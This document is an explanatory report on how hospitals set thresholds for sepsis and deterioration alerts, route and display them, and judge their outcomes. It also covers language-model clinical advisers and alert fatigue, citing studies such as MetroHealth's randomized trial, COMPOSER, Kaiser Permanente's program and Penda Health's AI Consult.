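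Dutta and colleagues chose a threshold of 9 by balancing sensitivity and specificity. The usual way to do this is to maximize their sum, which gives the same threshold as maximizing net benefit with p equal to the prevalence. At a prevalence of 2.9%, this implies that missing one case is as bad as raising 33 false alerts. Some hospitals might agree with that weighting, but they should choose it deliberately.

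Net benefit also counts a late true alert as much as an early one, a weakness that matters for sepsis. At Tufts, the median warning time was two hours. If alerts with less warning than that did not help patients, the example hospital's net benefit at a p of 10% would fall from 7 to −3 per 1,000.

### How many alerts staff can assess

A threshold can have a good net benefit and still produce more alerts than staff can handle. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the benefit that remains when capacity is limited the "realized net benefit". In one example, a model recommends patients for intensive care, but only three beds are free. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the lost benefit, though each false positive then reduces the net benefit by more.

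Suppose the example hospital has one nurse who can assess five alerts a day, or at most 1,825 of the 2,807 alerts in a year. If she assessed them in order of arrival, and that order were unrelated to risk, the net benefit at a p of 10% would fall from 7 to less than 5 per 1,000. A higher threshold would use her time better, because she would assess the patients with the highest scores instead of those whose alerts came first.

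The hospital should also staff for days with more alerts than average. Even if alerts arrived independently and at a constant rate, an average of 7.7 a day would mean 13 or more on about 18 days a year. In practice, they cluster. At Tufts, 13.6% of the scores from the first two hours of a stay reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% of later scores. Most of the work would therefore fall on the emergency department, probably at its busiest times. The hospital should count alerts by unit and hour of the day before it decides how many it can handle.

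### Counting stays or counting predictions

The calculations so far count each hospital stay once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues compared two ways of handling these repeated scores, using the same scores from 31,951 hospitalizations between August and October 2024. Clinicians could not see the scores.

The encounter-level analysis used one score from each stay. This was the highest score in the eight hours before onset for the 1,049 stays with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for the others. The AUROC was 0.86, and there were about 6 false alerts for each true one.

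The prediction-level analysis covered each stay hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. For each hour, it compared the patient's highest score from the previous two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight. It then averaged the results over all hours, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The AUROC was 0.62, and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

The encounter-level result is too favorable, partly because the evaluator chooses the score using the time sepsis began, which a clinician at the bedside does not know. If a patient's score peaked 20 hours before onset, a nurse would have received an alert and probably found nothing, yet the analysis discards that score. Patients without sepsis also had little time to trigger a false alert, because half left within 4.7 hours. Tuttle and colleagues add that the sensitivity and specificity cover different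 lengths of time, so the AUROC that combines them does not correspond to any decision a clinician makes.

Using the highest score can also make a model look worse than it is if patients without sepsis are observed for longer, as they were at Michigan. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* shortened those patients' records to about the same length as those of patients with sepsis, and the encounter-level AUROC on the Berlin data rose by 0.08.

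The prediction-level method avoids choosing scores with hindsight, but its results depend heavily on the time horizon, which is the period after a score in which sepsis must begin for the score to count as correct. At Michigan, Wong and colleagues calculated an NNE of 69 for a 4-hour horizon, 35 for 12 hours and 8 for the rest of the stay. An alert nine hours before onset counts as false under an eight-hour horizon, even if it led a nurse to watch the patient more closely. The method also counts repeated high scores in one patient as separate alerts, even if the team is already treating the patient.

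The way analysts combine predictions from different hours may matter too. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC fell only from 0.89 per encounter to 0.84 per prediction, also with an eight-hour horizon. Staff there had trained the model on local data, whereas Tufts used the general version, which could explain part of the difference. But 72% of sepsis cases at Tufts began within 12 hours of admission. An AUROC calculated separately for each hour doesn't measure whether a model correctly assigns higher risk to new arrivals than to patients later in their stay, and there are few later cases to test the model on.

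An encounter-level result is more relevant if a flag puts the patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay. A prediction-level result is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert appears. Neither gives the number of alerts the nurse will receive, so analysts have to run the planned alert rule on the stored scores and count the alerts.

*Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* (Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many alerts a model would produce with different thresholds, intervals between predictions and pauses after an alert. The model predicts cardiac arrest, unplanned intubation and similar emergencies in children's intensive care. The study used 60,251 patient-days of records from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. With hourly predictions and a 12-hour pause, a threshold that caught 80% of emergencies produced about 10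 alerts per 12-hour shift in a 100-bed unit.

They also compared the model with the unit's existing rule-based warning tool, at a threshold where both caught the same share of emergencies. The old tool's NNE per admission was 1.6 times as high as the model's (9.4 compared with 6.0), but it produced more than three times as many alerts per patient-day because it repeatedly raised false alarms for the same children. A hospital that looked only at the NNE per admission would have underestimated how much work the new model could save.

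Mehta and colleagues calculated the alert rate for each admission and then averaged the rates, so a two-day stay counted as much as a two-month one. To plan staffing, a hospital should instead divide its total alerts by its total patient-days.

### Muting repeat alerts

A patient whose score stays above the threshold could trigger a new alert every 15 minutes. Hospitals therefore often mute the alert, meaning the software raises no more alerts for that patient for a set number of hours.

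Muting greatly reduces the number of alerts. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy*, a threshold that caught 80% of sepsis produced 0.55 alarms an hour for each Berlin patient without sepsis. Muting for four hours cut this to 0.14, which is still more than three alarms per patient per day, or about 67 a day for 20 such patients. The rate in patients with sepsis fell by about the same proportion, from 0.74 to 0.18 an hour, so the remaining alarms were no more likely to be true. Wong and colleagues likewise found that muting for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts but left the PPV low.

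Muting can also suppress a later alert that would have warned of sepsis. Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold at 1:00 a.m., the nurse finds nothing wrong, and sepsis begins at 9:30 a.m. With an eight-hour mute, the software sends no further alerts until 9:00 a.m., however high the score climbs. When Tuttle and colleagues added an eight-hour mute to their prediction-level analysis, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely above chance. They attribute the drop to early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis and suppress the alerts closer to onset.

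The harm may be smaller than the 0.53 suggests. If the calculation treats a muted score as a low one, it counts a patient as missed even though her nurse received an alert a few hours earlier and may still be watching her. The danger is greatest when the nurse has examined the patient, dismissed the alert and moved on to other patients.

A shorter mute reduces this danger but allows more repeat alerts. The hospital could also let a much higher score, or a sharp rise, override the mute. It should test any such rule on the stored scores, counting both the extra alerts and the cases the mute would otherwise have hidden.

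Even a long mute does not make each alert reliable. In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran the Philadelphia model silently from January to April 2026 with a 12-hour mute. Its PPV was 12% per admission but 4% per alert. Some children triggered an alert about every 12 hours, as often as the mute allowed, for three days before their first emergency.

### Finding a threshold that works

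The hospital can turn all this into a procedure with three limits, which it should set before looking at the results:

1. **Set the tolerable workload.** The people who will respond decide how many alerts they can properly assess per shift, including busy shifts.
2. **Set the minimum sensitivity.** Clinicians decide what share of cases the alert must catch to justify the effort. If staff already recognize most cases early, they should count only the cases in which the alert would come before staff had acted.
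3. **Set the useful lead time.** This is the time staff need to see the alert, examine the patient and start treatment. An alert that comes later than this does not count as catching the case. In Philadelphia, the minimum was one hour.
4. **Test the thresholds.** Analysts run the complete alert rule, including any mute, on the stored scores at each threshold. They record the alerts per shift, the sensitivity with enough lead time, and the PPV.

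If several thresholds meet all three limits, the hospital can choose the one with the highest net benefit at the agreed p.

Suppose the example hospital can handle 10 alerts a day, wants to catch at least half of its sepsis cases, and needs 45 minutes' warning. A threshold of 25 would produce about 8 alerts a day with a sensitivity of 62%, but only about 46% of cases would be flagged early enough, because a quarter of the true alerts at Tufts came 45 minutes or less before onset. The hospital has room for two more alerts a day, so it could try slightly lower thresholds. If it reaches 50% only at 12 alerts a day, no threshold meets all three requirements. The actual number of alerts would also be higher than 8 a day, because that figure counts each stay only once.

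In that case, the hospital could add staff or make the response quicker. It could also limit the alert to units where the model works better, or use different thresholds in different units. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all encounters but 18 for patients admitted from the emergency department. Even at 18, the model would have flagged 36% of those patients. The hospital also could not apply that threshold when patients arrive, because staff would not yet know who will be admitted.

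Tweedy and colleagues suggest an active notification only for the patients at highest risk and a passive display for the rest. If none of these changes is enough, the hospital should not launch the alert. It should not lower the minimum sensitivity until some threshold meets it, because that would defeat the purpose of setting a minimum.

A hospital replacing an older alert tool can start by setting the new model's threshold to produce the same number of alerts. When Tweedy and colleagues did this, the new model caught 61% of emergencies, compared with 39% for the old tool.

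The hospital should then check the chosen threshold on new patients, since it may partly fit chance patterns in the data used to choose it. The Philadelphia team kept the threshold that had caught 80% of emergencies in the 2021–2022 records. In the silent trial, the model produced 0.21 alerts per patient-day, close to the 0.20 expected from the old records, but it caught only 73% of emergencies. This drop could be due to chance, as there were only 99 emergencies. The silent trial was also stricter, because it excluded alerts from the last hour before an emergency, which the earlier test had counted.

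## Deciding who receives the alert and how it changes their work

After choosing an alert threshold, a hospital has to decide who receives the alerts, how and when they appear, and what the recipient should do next. These choices can matter as much as the model. In 2019, version 1 of Epic's sepsis model helped the MetroHealth system in Cleveland get antibiotics to emergency patients sooner, although the same product missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan.

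### How an accurate alert can fail to change care

A true alert helps the patient only if it comes before clinicians have acted, reaches someone who can act, and leads that person to act sooner. Each condition reduces the number of useful alerts.

MetroHealth ran the model silently for nine months before launch. *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021) reports a positive predictive value of 27% for death or a stay of at least three days in intensive care among patients with suspected infection. The alert came before antibiotics in 53.6% of cases. If true alerts came before antibiotics as often as other alerts did, about 14 in every 100 alerts were both true and early enough to speed up treatment. If staff answered 53% of those within an hour, the rate for TREWS, a sepsis alert system developed at Johns Hopkins University, about 8 of the original 100 alerts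 would be true, early enough, and answered within an hour.

A better model does not remove the timing problem. Wong and colleagues compared the timing of version 2's true alerts with that of clinicians' first orders. At Oregon Health & Science University, the median lead time was 3.4 hours, but at least a quarter of the true alerts came no earlier than the first order.

An alert can also arrive early but reach the wrong person. A bedside nurse usually cannot prescribe antibiotics and has to find a doctor and persuade them to do so. Doctors may not see alerts sent to them, however. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, point out that an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and will miss an alert that appears only when someone opens the patient's chart.

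### Choosing the recipient

| Recipient | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse | Sees the patient and opens the chart often | Usually needs a doctor to order treatment |
| Treating doctor | Can order tests and drugs at once | May be busy with other patients and not see the alert |
| Pharmacist | Can speed up the ordering and delivery of antibiotics | Can do little if the patient's problem is not an infection |
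| Remote nurse | Filters alerts before they reach the ward | Depends on a ward team that is free to respond |
| Rapid response team | Has critical care skills and no fixed ward | Does not know the patient and may receive many false alarms |

Boussina and colleagues chose nurses to receive alerts from COMPOSER, a sepsis model used in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health, because nurses open charts often. The nurse decides whether to call the doctor. MetroHealth showed its alert to the emergency staff and also messaged a pharmacist. According to PSQH's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis*, the pharmacist reviewed the chart and spoke with the treating clinician. If they suspected sepsis, the pharmacist helped speed up blood tests, antibiotics and fluids.

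Kaiser Permanente, which owns 21 hospitals in Northern California, sent its deterioration alerts to specially trained nurses working remotely rather than to ward staff (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*). After each alert, a remote nurse reviewed the patient's chart and called the hospital's rapid response nurse, who assessed the patient and contacted the physician. The physician could then begin a rescue protocol (which might include a transfer to intensive care), request an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both.

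RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, sends alerts to the rapid response team. Its staff considered alerting the attending physician or the bedside nurse before choosing the team, according to *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* in Becker's Hospital Review.

A hospital can use the timestamps in its own records to choose who receives the alert. If doctors order antibiotics promptly but patients wait another hour for the first dose, alerting the doctor will not help much, but alerting a pharmacist might. If nurses record worsening vital signs and nobody reviews them for hours, the rapid response team is a better choice. MetroHealth's planning committee took this approach when it agreed to aim for faster antibiotics and brought in pharmacists for that reason.

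People who will receive the alert should help design it. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, makes this point in an interview, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026). A nurse who specializes in software can explain how an alert moves through the EHR, but redesigning emergency triage also requires a nurse who works there and knows what it is like to receive an alert while assessing a patient.

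### Display, timing and the next step

An interruptive alert stops clinicians until they respond, while a passive one, such as a colored flag on a patient list, has no effect until someone notices it. Interrupting makes more sense when delay is dangerous and the recipient can act immediately, but it takes attention away from other patients, including when the alert is false.

COMPOSER's alert opens in the chart and prompts nurses to choose a response, such as notifying the doctor immediately or recording that they do not suspect an infection. Nurses closed only 5.9% of the alerts without answering. MetroHealth instead put a flag on the board that emergency staff already use to track patients. Nobody has compared the two displays with the same model and the same recipients, so these results don't show which is better.

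MetroHealth also decided not to display the score. Tarabichi explains that the team wanted an all-or-none signal because many clinicians struggle with statistical ideas such as calibration. A doctor who sees only a flag can't check the reasons for it, but the pharmacist's chart review at MetroHealth partly made up for this. A hospital without such a review should also show the findings behind the alert.

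RWJBarnabas divides Epic's Deterioration Index, a general risk score for hospital patients, into three levels: green up to 30, yellow from 31 to 59, and red from 60. The rapid response team receives an automatic message only when a patient reaches red. Tiers like these let ward staff see a worsening trend without calling the team for every patient in the middle range.

A later alert is sometimes more useful than an earlier one. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, clinicians at one hospital asked that TREWS alert them only after a sign of organ dysfunction, and it was set up that way there. Waiting reduces lead time but makes a doctor more likely to believe the alert. Kaiser's model predicts deterioration over the next 12 hours, which leaves time for a nurse to read the chart before anyone goes to the bedside.

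The alert should state the next step and who should take it. An alert that reads only "Possible sepsis" leaves a nurse to decide whether to repeat the vital signs, call the doctor or wait. A standing order for lactate and blood cultures would save time but could repeat tests the doctor has already ordered, so the software should check for recent orders first.

### Results from randomized trials

The published outcome studies differ greatly in how well they can separate the effect of an alert from everything else that happened.

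| Deployment | Recipient | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetroHealth | Emergency staff and pharmacists | 598 patients, randomized | Antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0 |
| COMPOSER | Emergency nurses | 6,217 patients, before and after | Sepsis mortality of 9.5%, against a forecast of 11.4% |
| Kaiser Permanente | Remote nurses, then rapid response nurses | 43,949 hospital stays, staggered launch | 30-day mortality 16% lower |
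| RWJBarnabas | Rapid response teams | 23,132 patients, before and after | Hospital mortality of 18.6%, down from 23.1% |
| TREWS | Treating clinicians | 6,877 patients, prompt responses against the rest | Hospital mortality 3.3 percentage points lower |

The MetroHealth study is the only randomized one in the table. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports on adults who came to the main emergency department between August and December 2019. The hospital allocated them by the last digit of an internal ID number. In one group, an alert produced the flag and the message to the pharmacist, and in the other, the software recorded the alert without showing it to staff. Staff had already learned a standard response to sepsis and could use it for every patient, so the comparison tests only the flag and the message.

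Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the control group. The software could only have sped up treatment if its alert came first. Among the 341 patients for whom it did, the gap in time to antibiotics was wider (2.7 hours compared with 3.6).

In Tarabichi's study, the median time from alert to antibiotic order was 0.6 hours with a visible alert and 1.4 hours without. The time from the order to the first dose also fell, from 0.7 hours to 0.4. A risk score can't deliver a drug, so the second improvement probably came from the pharmacists. Antibiotic and fluid use did not increase.

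Fewer patients died in hospital in the alert group (13 of 285, or 4.6%) than in the control group (25 of 313, or 8.0%), but the difference could be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from a very slight increase in mortality to a fall of about 7 percentage points. The same clinicians treated both groups, so if the alerts made them more watchful with all patients, the trial would have underestimated the benefit. The trial also took place in a single emergency department over only a few months.

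*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviews 11 studies, only three of which measured what happened after an alert went live. One was a cluster-randomized trial in Thailand, which randomized groups of patients rather than individuals. When clinicians had a machine learning alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. By three hours, the difference had narrowed to about 5.5 percentage points, as some patients without an alert received antibiotics later.

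Escobar and colleagues cite a 2014 randomized trial by Kollef and colleagues in which alerts were sent to rapid response teams. Patients whose alerts were visible had shorter hospital stays, but similar rates of intensive care admission and death in hospital to those whose alerts were hidden. The trial was far smaller than the Kaiser study and could have missed a modest effect on deaths. Still, its results are a reason for caution about the much larger mortality reductions in nonrandomized studies.

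MetroHealth's method would suit many other hospitals. MetroHealth randomized patients partly because it had few resources for the launch, did not know whether the alert would work locally and wanted a proper comparison group. A hospital that already plans to introduce an alert in stages can show it for half of its patients for a few months at little extra cost.

### Before-and-after studies

Most hospitals switch an alert on for everyone and compare the results with those from before the launch. Other changes in care can then explain part of the difference, as in the Prisma Health study of Epic's model. So can the training and attention from managers that usually come with a launch.

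In the COMPOSER study, in-hospital mortality among sepsis patients fell by 0.8 percentage points, from 10.3% in the 705 days before launch to 9.5% in the 145 days after it. Boussina and colleagues report a reduction of 1.9 points because their statistical model, which adjusts for trends and patient characteristics, forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen to 11.4%. More than half of the reported reduction therefore depends on the forecast rise. The forecast may be right, but its 95% interval ran from 9.8% to 13.0%, and the lower end is close to the observed 9.5%.

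Mortality fell significantly at the emergency department that mainly serves patients with little access to care, but not at the one in the specialist referral center. Compliance with the standard set of sepsis treatments rose at both, from 48% to 53% overall. This increase makes it plausible that the alert changed care, although five months is a short time to judge whether the change will last.

Kaiser's staggered launch allows a stronger comparison because hospitals that had not yet started the program could serve as controls for those that had. The program started at 19 hospitals on different dates between August 2016 and February 2019. The researchers calculated the same risk score for patients in both groups of hospitals and compared only those who reached the alert threshold. Of these patients, 15.8% died within 30 days of reaching the threshold where the program was running, and 20.4%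 where it was not. After adjustment for illness severity, time trends and other factors, the risk of death was 16% lower with the program (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%).

Yet Escobar and colleagues could not find what caused the improvement. Vital-sign measurements, treatments and decisions about resuscitation did not differ in clinically important ways. Patients in the program were less likely to die without a palliative care referral, which may have helped them but does not explain why fewer died. The researchers accept that a broader change in hospital culture could be responsible. The first three hospitals launched the program in random order, but practical considerations determined the order for the rest.

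The newest large study, led by Thomas Nahass, evaluated the automatic rapid response alerts at RWJBarnabas's 11 hospitals. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the risk-adjusted odds of death in hospital among high-risk patients were 18% lower after launch. The unadjusted percentages give a reduction of 24%, so adjusting for differences between the earlier and later patients removed about a quarter of the apparent improvement. The 18% would still include the effect of any differences that the records do not capture.

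The researchers attribute the improvement to staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the EHR and the automatic messages together. The study supports the program as a whole, so a hospital that bought the score and set up the messages without the training should not expect the same result. Not every message led to a full response. The team was formally activated in 37.5% of high-risk stays after launch, up from 25.3% before.

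*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) evaluates the same Epic score at another hospital, where an alert prompted nurses and physicians to assess the patient together. The study covers 9,938 patients on four general medicine units. It uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it instead of comparing different periods. These patients have almost the same predicted risk, but only those above the threshold trigger an alert. The alert reduced the share of patients who needed a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or resuscitation by 10.4 percentage points.

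This result applies to patients near the threshold and is weak evidence about the sickest ones. It also counts a rapid response call as a bad outcome, whereas RWJBarnabas planned for more calls. If an alert already brings nurses and doctors to the bedside, they may no longer need to call the rapid response team. A hospital should therefore decide before launch whether it wants more calls or fewer, because otherwise it could present either result as a success.

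### Comparing prompt responses with the rest

The evidence for TREWS comes from a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, all of whom had an alert before they received antibiotics. The study compared patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours with all the others. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with prompt confirmation. Nobody assigned patients to a prompt or a slow response, so the study was not a trial, although *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls it one.

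Clinicians decide which alerts to answer first, and the patients they choose differ from the rest. Suppose 200 patients have sepsis and a prompt response makes no difference to any of them. Half have obvious symptoms, and 10% of these die. The other half have vague symptoms, and 20% die. If clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the vague ones, the results are:

| | Obvious | Vague | Deaths | Mortality |
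|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt response | 80 | 40 | 16 | 13.3% |
| Late or no response | 20 | 60 | 14 | 17.5% |

Prompt responses appear to reduce mortality by 4.2 percentage points, although in this example they prevent no deaths. Adams and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences in patients' condition, which should remove some of this bias. They could not adjust for how ill a patient looked or how busy the ward was. A busy ward can delay both the response to the alert and the rest of the patient's care. Bias may also make prompt responses look less effective than they are, because staff tend to respond fastest to the patients most likely to die.

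In a clearer example, from the COMPOSER study, Boussina and colleagues estimate that an 80-year-old man with a given level of illness would receive antibiotics 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse answered that she would notify the doctor immediately, and 14.5 hours after arrival if she answered that she did not suspect an infection. They suggest that faster treatment after notification could plausibly explain the fall in mortality. But nurses call the doctor about patients who seem infected, and doctors would treat those patients sooner even without an alert.

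How clinicians respond is still worth recording. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 TREWS alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. These figures suggest that clinicians took the alerts seriously. But to measure the effect on patients, a hospital should compare all patients who triggered a visible alert with all patients who triggered a hidden one, whether or not anybody responded, as MetroHealth did.

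### A language-model adviser in Kenyan clinics

Language-model advice has its own delivery problems because it is longer than a flag and a clinician may need to read it during a visit. The best-studied example is AI Consult, which is used in Penda Health's primary care clinics. Most patients there go home after a short visit, so the results may not apply to hospital wards.

AI Consult runs in the background while the clinician fills in the record, and color-codes its response. Green means no concerns were found, yellow marks advice the clinician may choose to read, and red marks a possible safety problem that the clinician must review before continuing. The clinician makes the final decision in every case. Only the most serious warnings interrupt the clinician's work, and a busy clinician does not have to remember to ask for help.

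Korom and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians with and without access to the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians graded a random sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with access. About 4% of patients in each group later said they did not feel better, with no significant difference between the groups.

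At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, whether or not the clinician had access to the tool. For clinicians without access, the software generated the warnings but did not display them. Penda then began an active rollout in which respected colleagues explained the tool's value, managers tracked how each clinician used it, and clinicians received feedback and recognition. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to about 20% among clinicians with access and stayed at about 40% among the others.

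Clinicians with access also began to trigger fewer red warnings, which suggests they learned from earlier ones. But the same model produced the warnings and judged whether the clinician had resolved them, and adding a missing detail to the notes could be enough to clear a warning. The physicians' grades are better evidence because they did not come from the model, although they too relied on the written record. OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model, took part in the study.

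### Use over the course of a shift

Clinicians may use a tool less over time even if its advice is good. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a four-week study in Nature Medicine of SHAKED, an emergency department adviser built on several language models. The study included 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled responses clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28%.

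The study is probably the one registered at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, Israel. The registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2025), describes an observational study comparing two emergency department wings on the same main measures, length of stay and the time taken by consultations.

The effect of each hour adds up over a shift. A doctor with an even chance of opening the tool at the start would have a 42% chance an hour later and only a 12% chance after six hours. Yesil concludes that shift fatigue drove the decline in use from 68% to 30% over four weeks, but shifts presumably did not get longer from week to week, so novelty wearing off is a more likely explanation. The hourly decline could reflect tiredness, crowding later in the shift, or doctors having fewer questions once they know their patients.

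The odds of doctors using the tool were still about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they seem to have kept it for the tasks where they found it most helpful. Patients stayed a mean or median of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant.

SHAKED depended on doctors opening it, whereas AI Consult ran automatically and interrupted only for red warnings. Penda also kept encouraging its clinicians. The two studies had very different settings, so they cannot show which of these differences mattered. A hospital testing a tool that clinicians must open should still record its use by week and by hour of the shift, because average use in the first week could greatly overstate how much clinicians will use it.

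### What the alerts cost staff

An alert creates work for whoever receives it, and often for several other people. At RWJBarnabas, 122 more of every 1,000 high-risk stays had a rapid response activation. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly, but the extra rapid response visits still took up critical care staff's time.

How many alerts each person handles depends heavily on how the hospital divides the work. COMPOSER produced about 235 alerts a month, but only 1.65 per nurse. At Duke University Hospital, deterioration alerts from the intermediate care units all go to the response team's charge nurse, who receives 8.7 a day, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. By April, the system had sent 3,966 notifications about 1,437 hospital stays, or nearly three per stay. One person who handles alerts every day gains experience with them but also has to deal with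 all the repeats.

Kaiser's program needed the most staff. It had rapid response nurses on duty around the clock with no regular patients, in addition to the nurses who screened alerts remotely. The model raised about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, so a hospital with 350 ward patients would get about 10. If every alert required a 10-minute chart review and a 30-minute patient assessment, those alerts would take nearly seven hours of nursing time a day, before any treatment. Kaiser spread the cost of remote screening over 21 hospitals, which a single hospital cannot do. Escobar and colleagues say the approach may not be feasible for many hospitals.

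Attention to flagged patients can also mean worse care for others. Escobar and colleagues checked for this among 504,889 hospital stays without an alert. Mortality was no higher where the program was running, but the rate of discharge was 2% lower, which means slightly longer stays. The program may not have caused this difference, but few studies have looked for such an effect. Boussina and colleagues, for instance, did not measure what happened to patients who triggered an alert but did not have sepsis, so their results do not show whether these patients received unnecessary antibiotics or tests.

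These studies count alerts and calls more often than they measure how long responses take. During a pilot, a hospital can time a sample of responses from the first message to the last note in the record, including the calls a nurse makes to reach a doctor. Goettl warns that developers often give nurses tools built without their involvement, which can add to nurses' work without solving a problem they have. If an alert moves 20 minutes of work from a doctor to a nurse, the hospital should count those minutes when it sets staffing for the ward.

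## Measuring and reducing alert fatigue

Alerts take up staff attention as well as time, and the remedy for alert fatigue depends on its cause. If a hospital removes half of its alerts and the same proportion of the remaining ones are wrong, nurses have fewer alerts to handle but still have little reason to read them.

### Overload and learned inattention

Overload means that clinicians receive more alerts than they can sort through while treating complicated patients, so they miss some that matter. Learned inattention means that an alert has been wrong or redundant so often that a clinician closes it unread, even on a quiet day. Showing fewer alerts at a time should help with overload. To address learned inattention, the hospital has to make the alert right more often or retire it. A new color or wording might win back attention for a few weeks.

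In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the effects of workload from those of repeated alerts, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received nearly 1.3 million reminders, for example about vaccines or diabetes tests, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. With each additional reminder per visit, they were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients or visits made no difference, so a heavy caseload alone does not explain the overrides.

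The researchers tested for learned inattention by following six newly launched reminders for at least six months. Only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, had an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop, probably because many patients had already received the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined.

Ancker and colleagues conclude that overload explains the overrides better than learned inattention does, but their results support this less firmly than they seem to. A reminder often doesn't need to be repeated once a clinician accepts it, but it may return at the next visit if she rejects it. Clinicians who reject more reminders would then see more repeats, and more reminders per visit, even if repetition had no effect on them. Repeats could also produce learned inattention. After overriding a drug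 alert once, clinicians overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 58.4% if they had accepted the first one. Some may have stopped reading the alerts, and others had made up their minds about that patient.

Findings from other studies are mixed on whether attention fades. In a randomized study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, consistent with learned inattention. But *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found no decline for an alert about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of common painkillers such as ibuprofen. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of these alerts every year from 2020 to 2024, while the number of alerts per year rose from 232 to 612. They accepted 96% when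 the patient had not taken such a drug before and 40% when the patient had, so many overrides probably reflect a judgment about the patient. Each clinician may have seen only a few of these alerts, though, and clinicians might accept a daily alert less often.

Both mechanisms probably operate. A hospital can cut needless repeats without settling the question, because either explanation predicts that this will help.

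### What an override rate can show

Most evidence on overrides concerns medication alerts, which usually appear when a doctor orders a drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The rates were 82% to 97% for dose alerts, 56% to 96% for drug interaction alerts, and 2% to 87% for alerts about drug use in older patients.

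Override rates also vary by setting. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* found that physicians in an academic emergency department overrode 64% of 102,887 alerts. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three English cardiology wards override 69% of 199 alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reported a 95% override rate at two Saudi hospitals, where inpatient prescribers received 323 alerts for every 100 drugs they ordered. Clinicians in the New York clinics accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts.

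A high override rate does not prove that clinicians have stopped paying attention. In the earlier example hospital, where the PPV was 14.6%, a nurse who judged every sepsis alert correctly would still dismiss 85% of them. In the emergency department study, physicians overrode fewer alerts for the most severely ill patients (57%) than for the least ill (69%). If overload alone explained the overrides, one might expect the reverse, since the sickest patients usually need the most work.

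An override can also be the start of a sensible response. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports on 1,243 alerts about managing high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Users overrode 742 of them, and in 88% of those cases said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. That is reassuring if they did so, but some may have selected a reason from the list just to dismiss the alert quickly.

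Clinicians are right to override some alerts because the alerts are poorly designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt to verify a new patient's home medications that appeared if a physician opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Another alert appeared when an outpatient clinician happened to open the record, and closer attention from physicians would not have fixed either problem.

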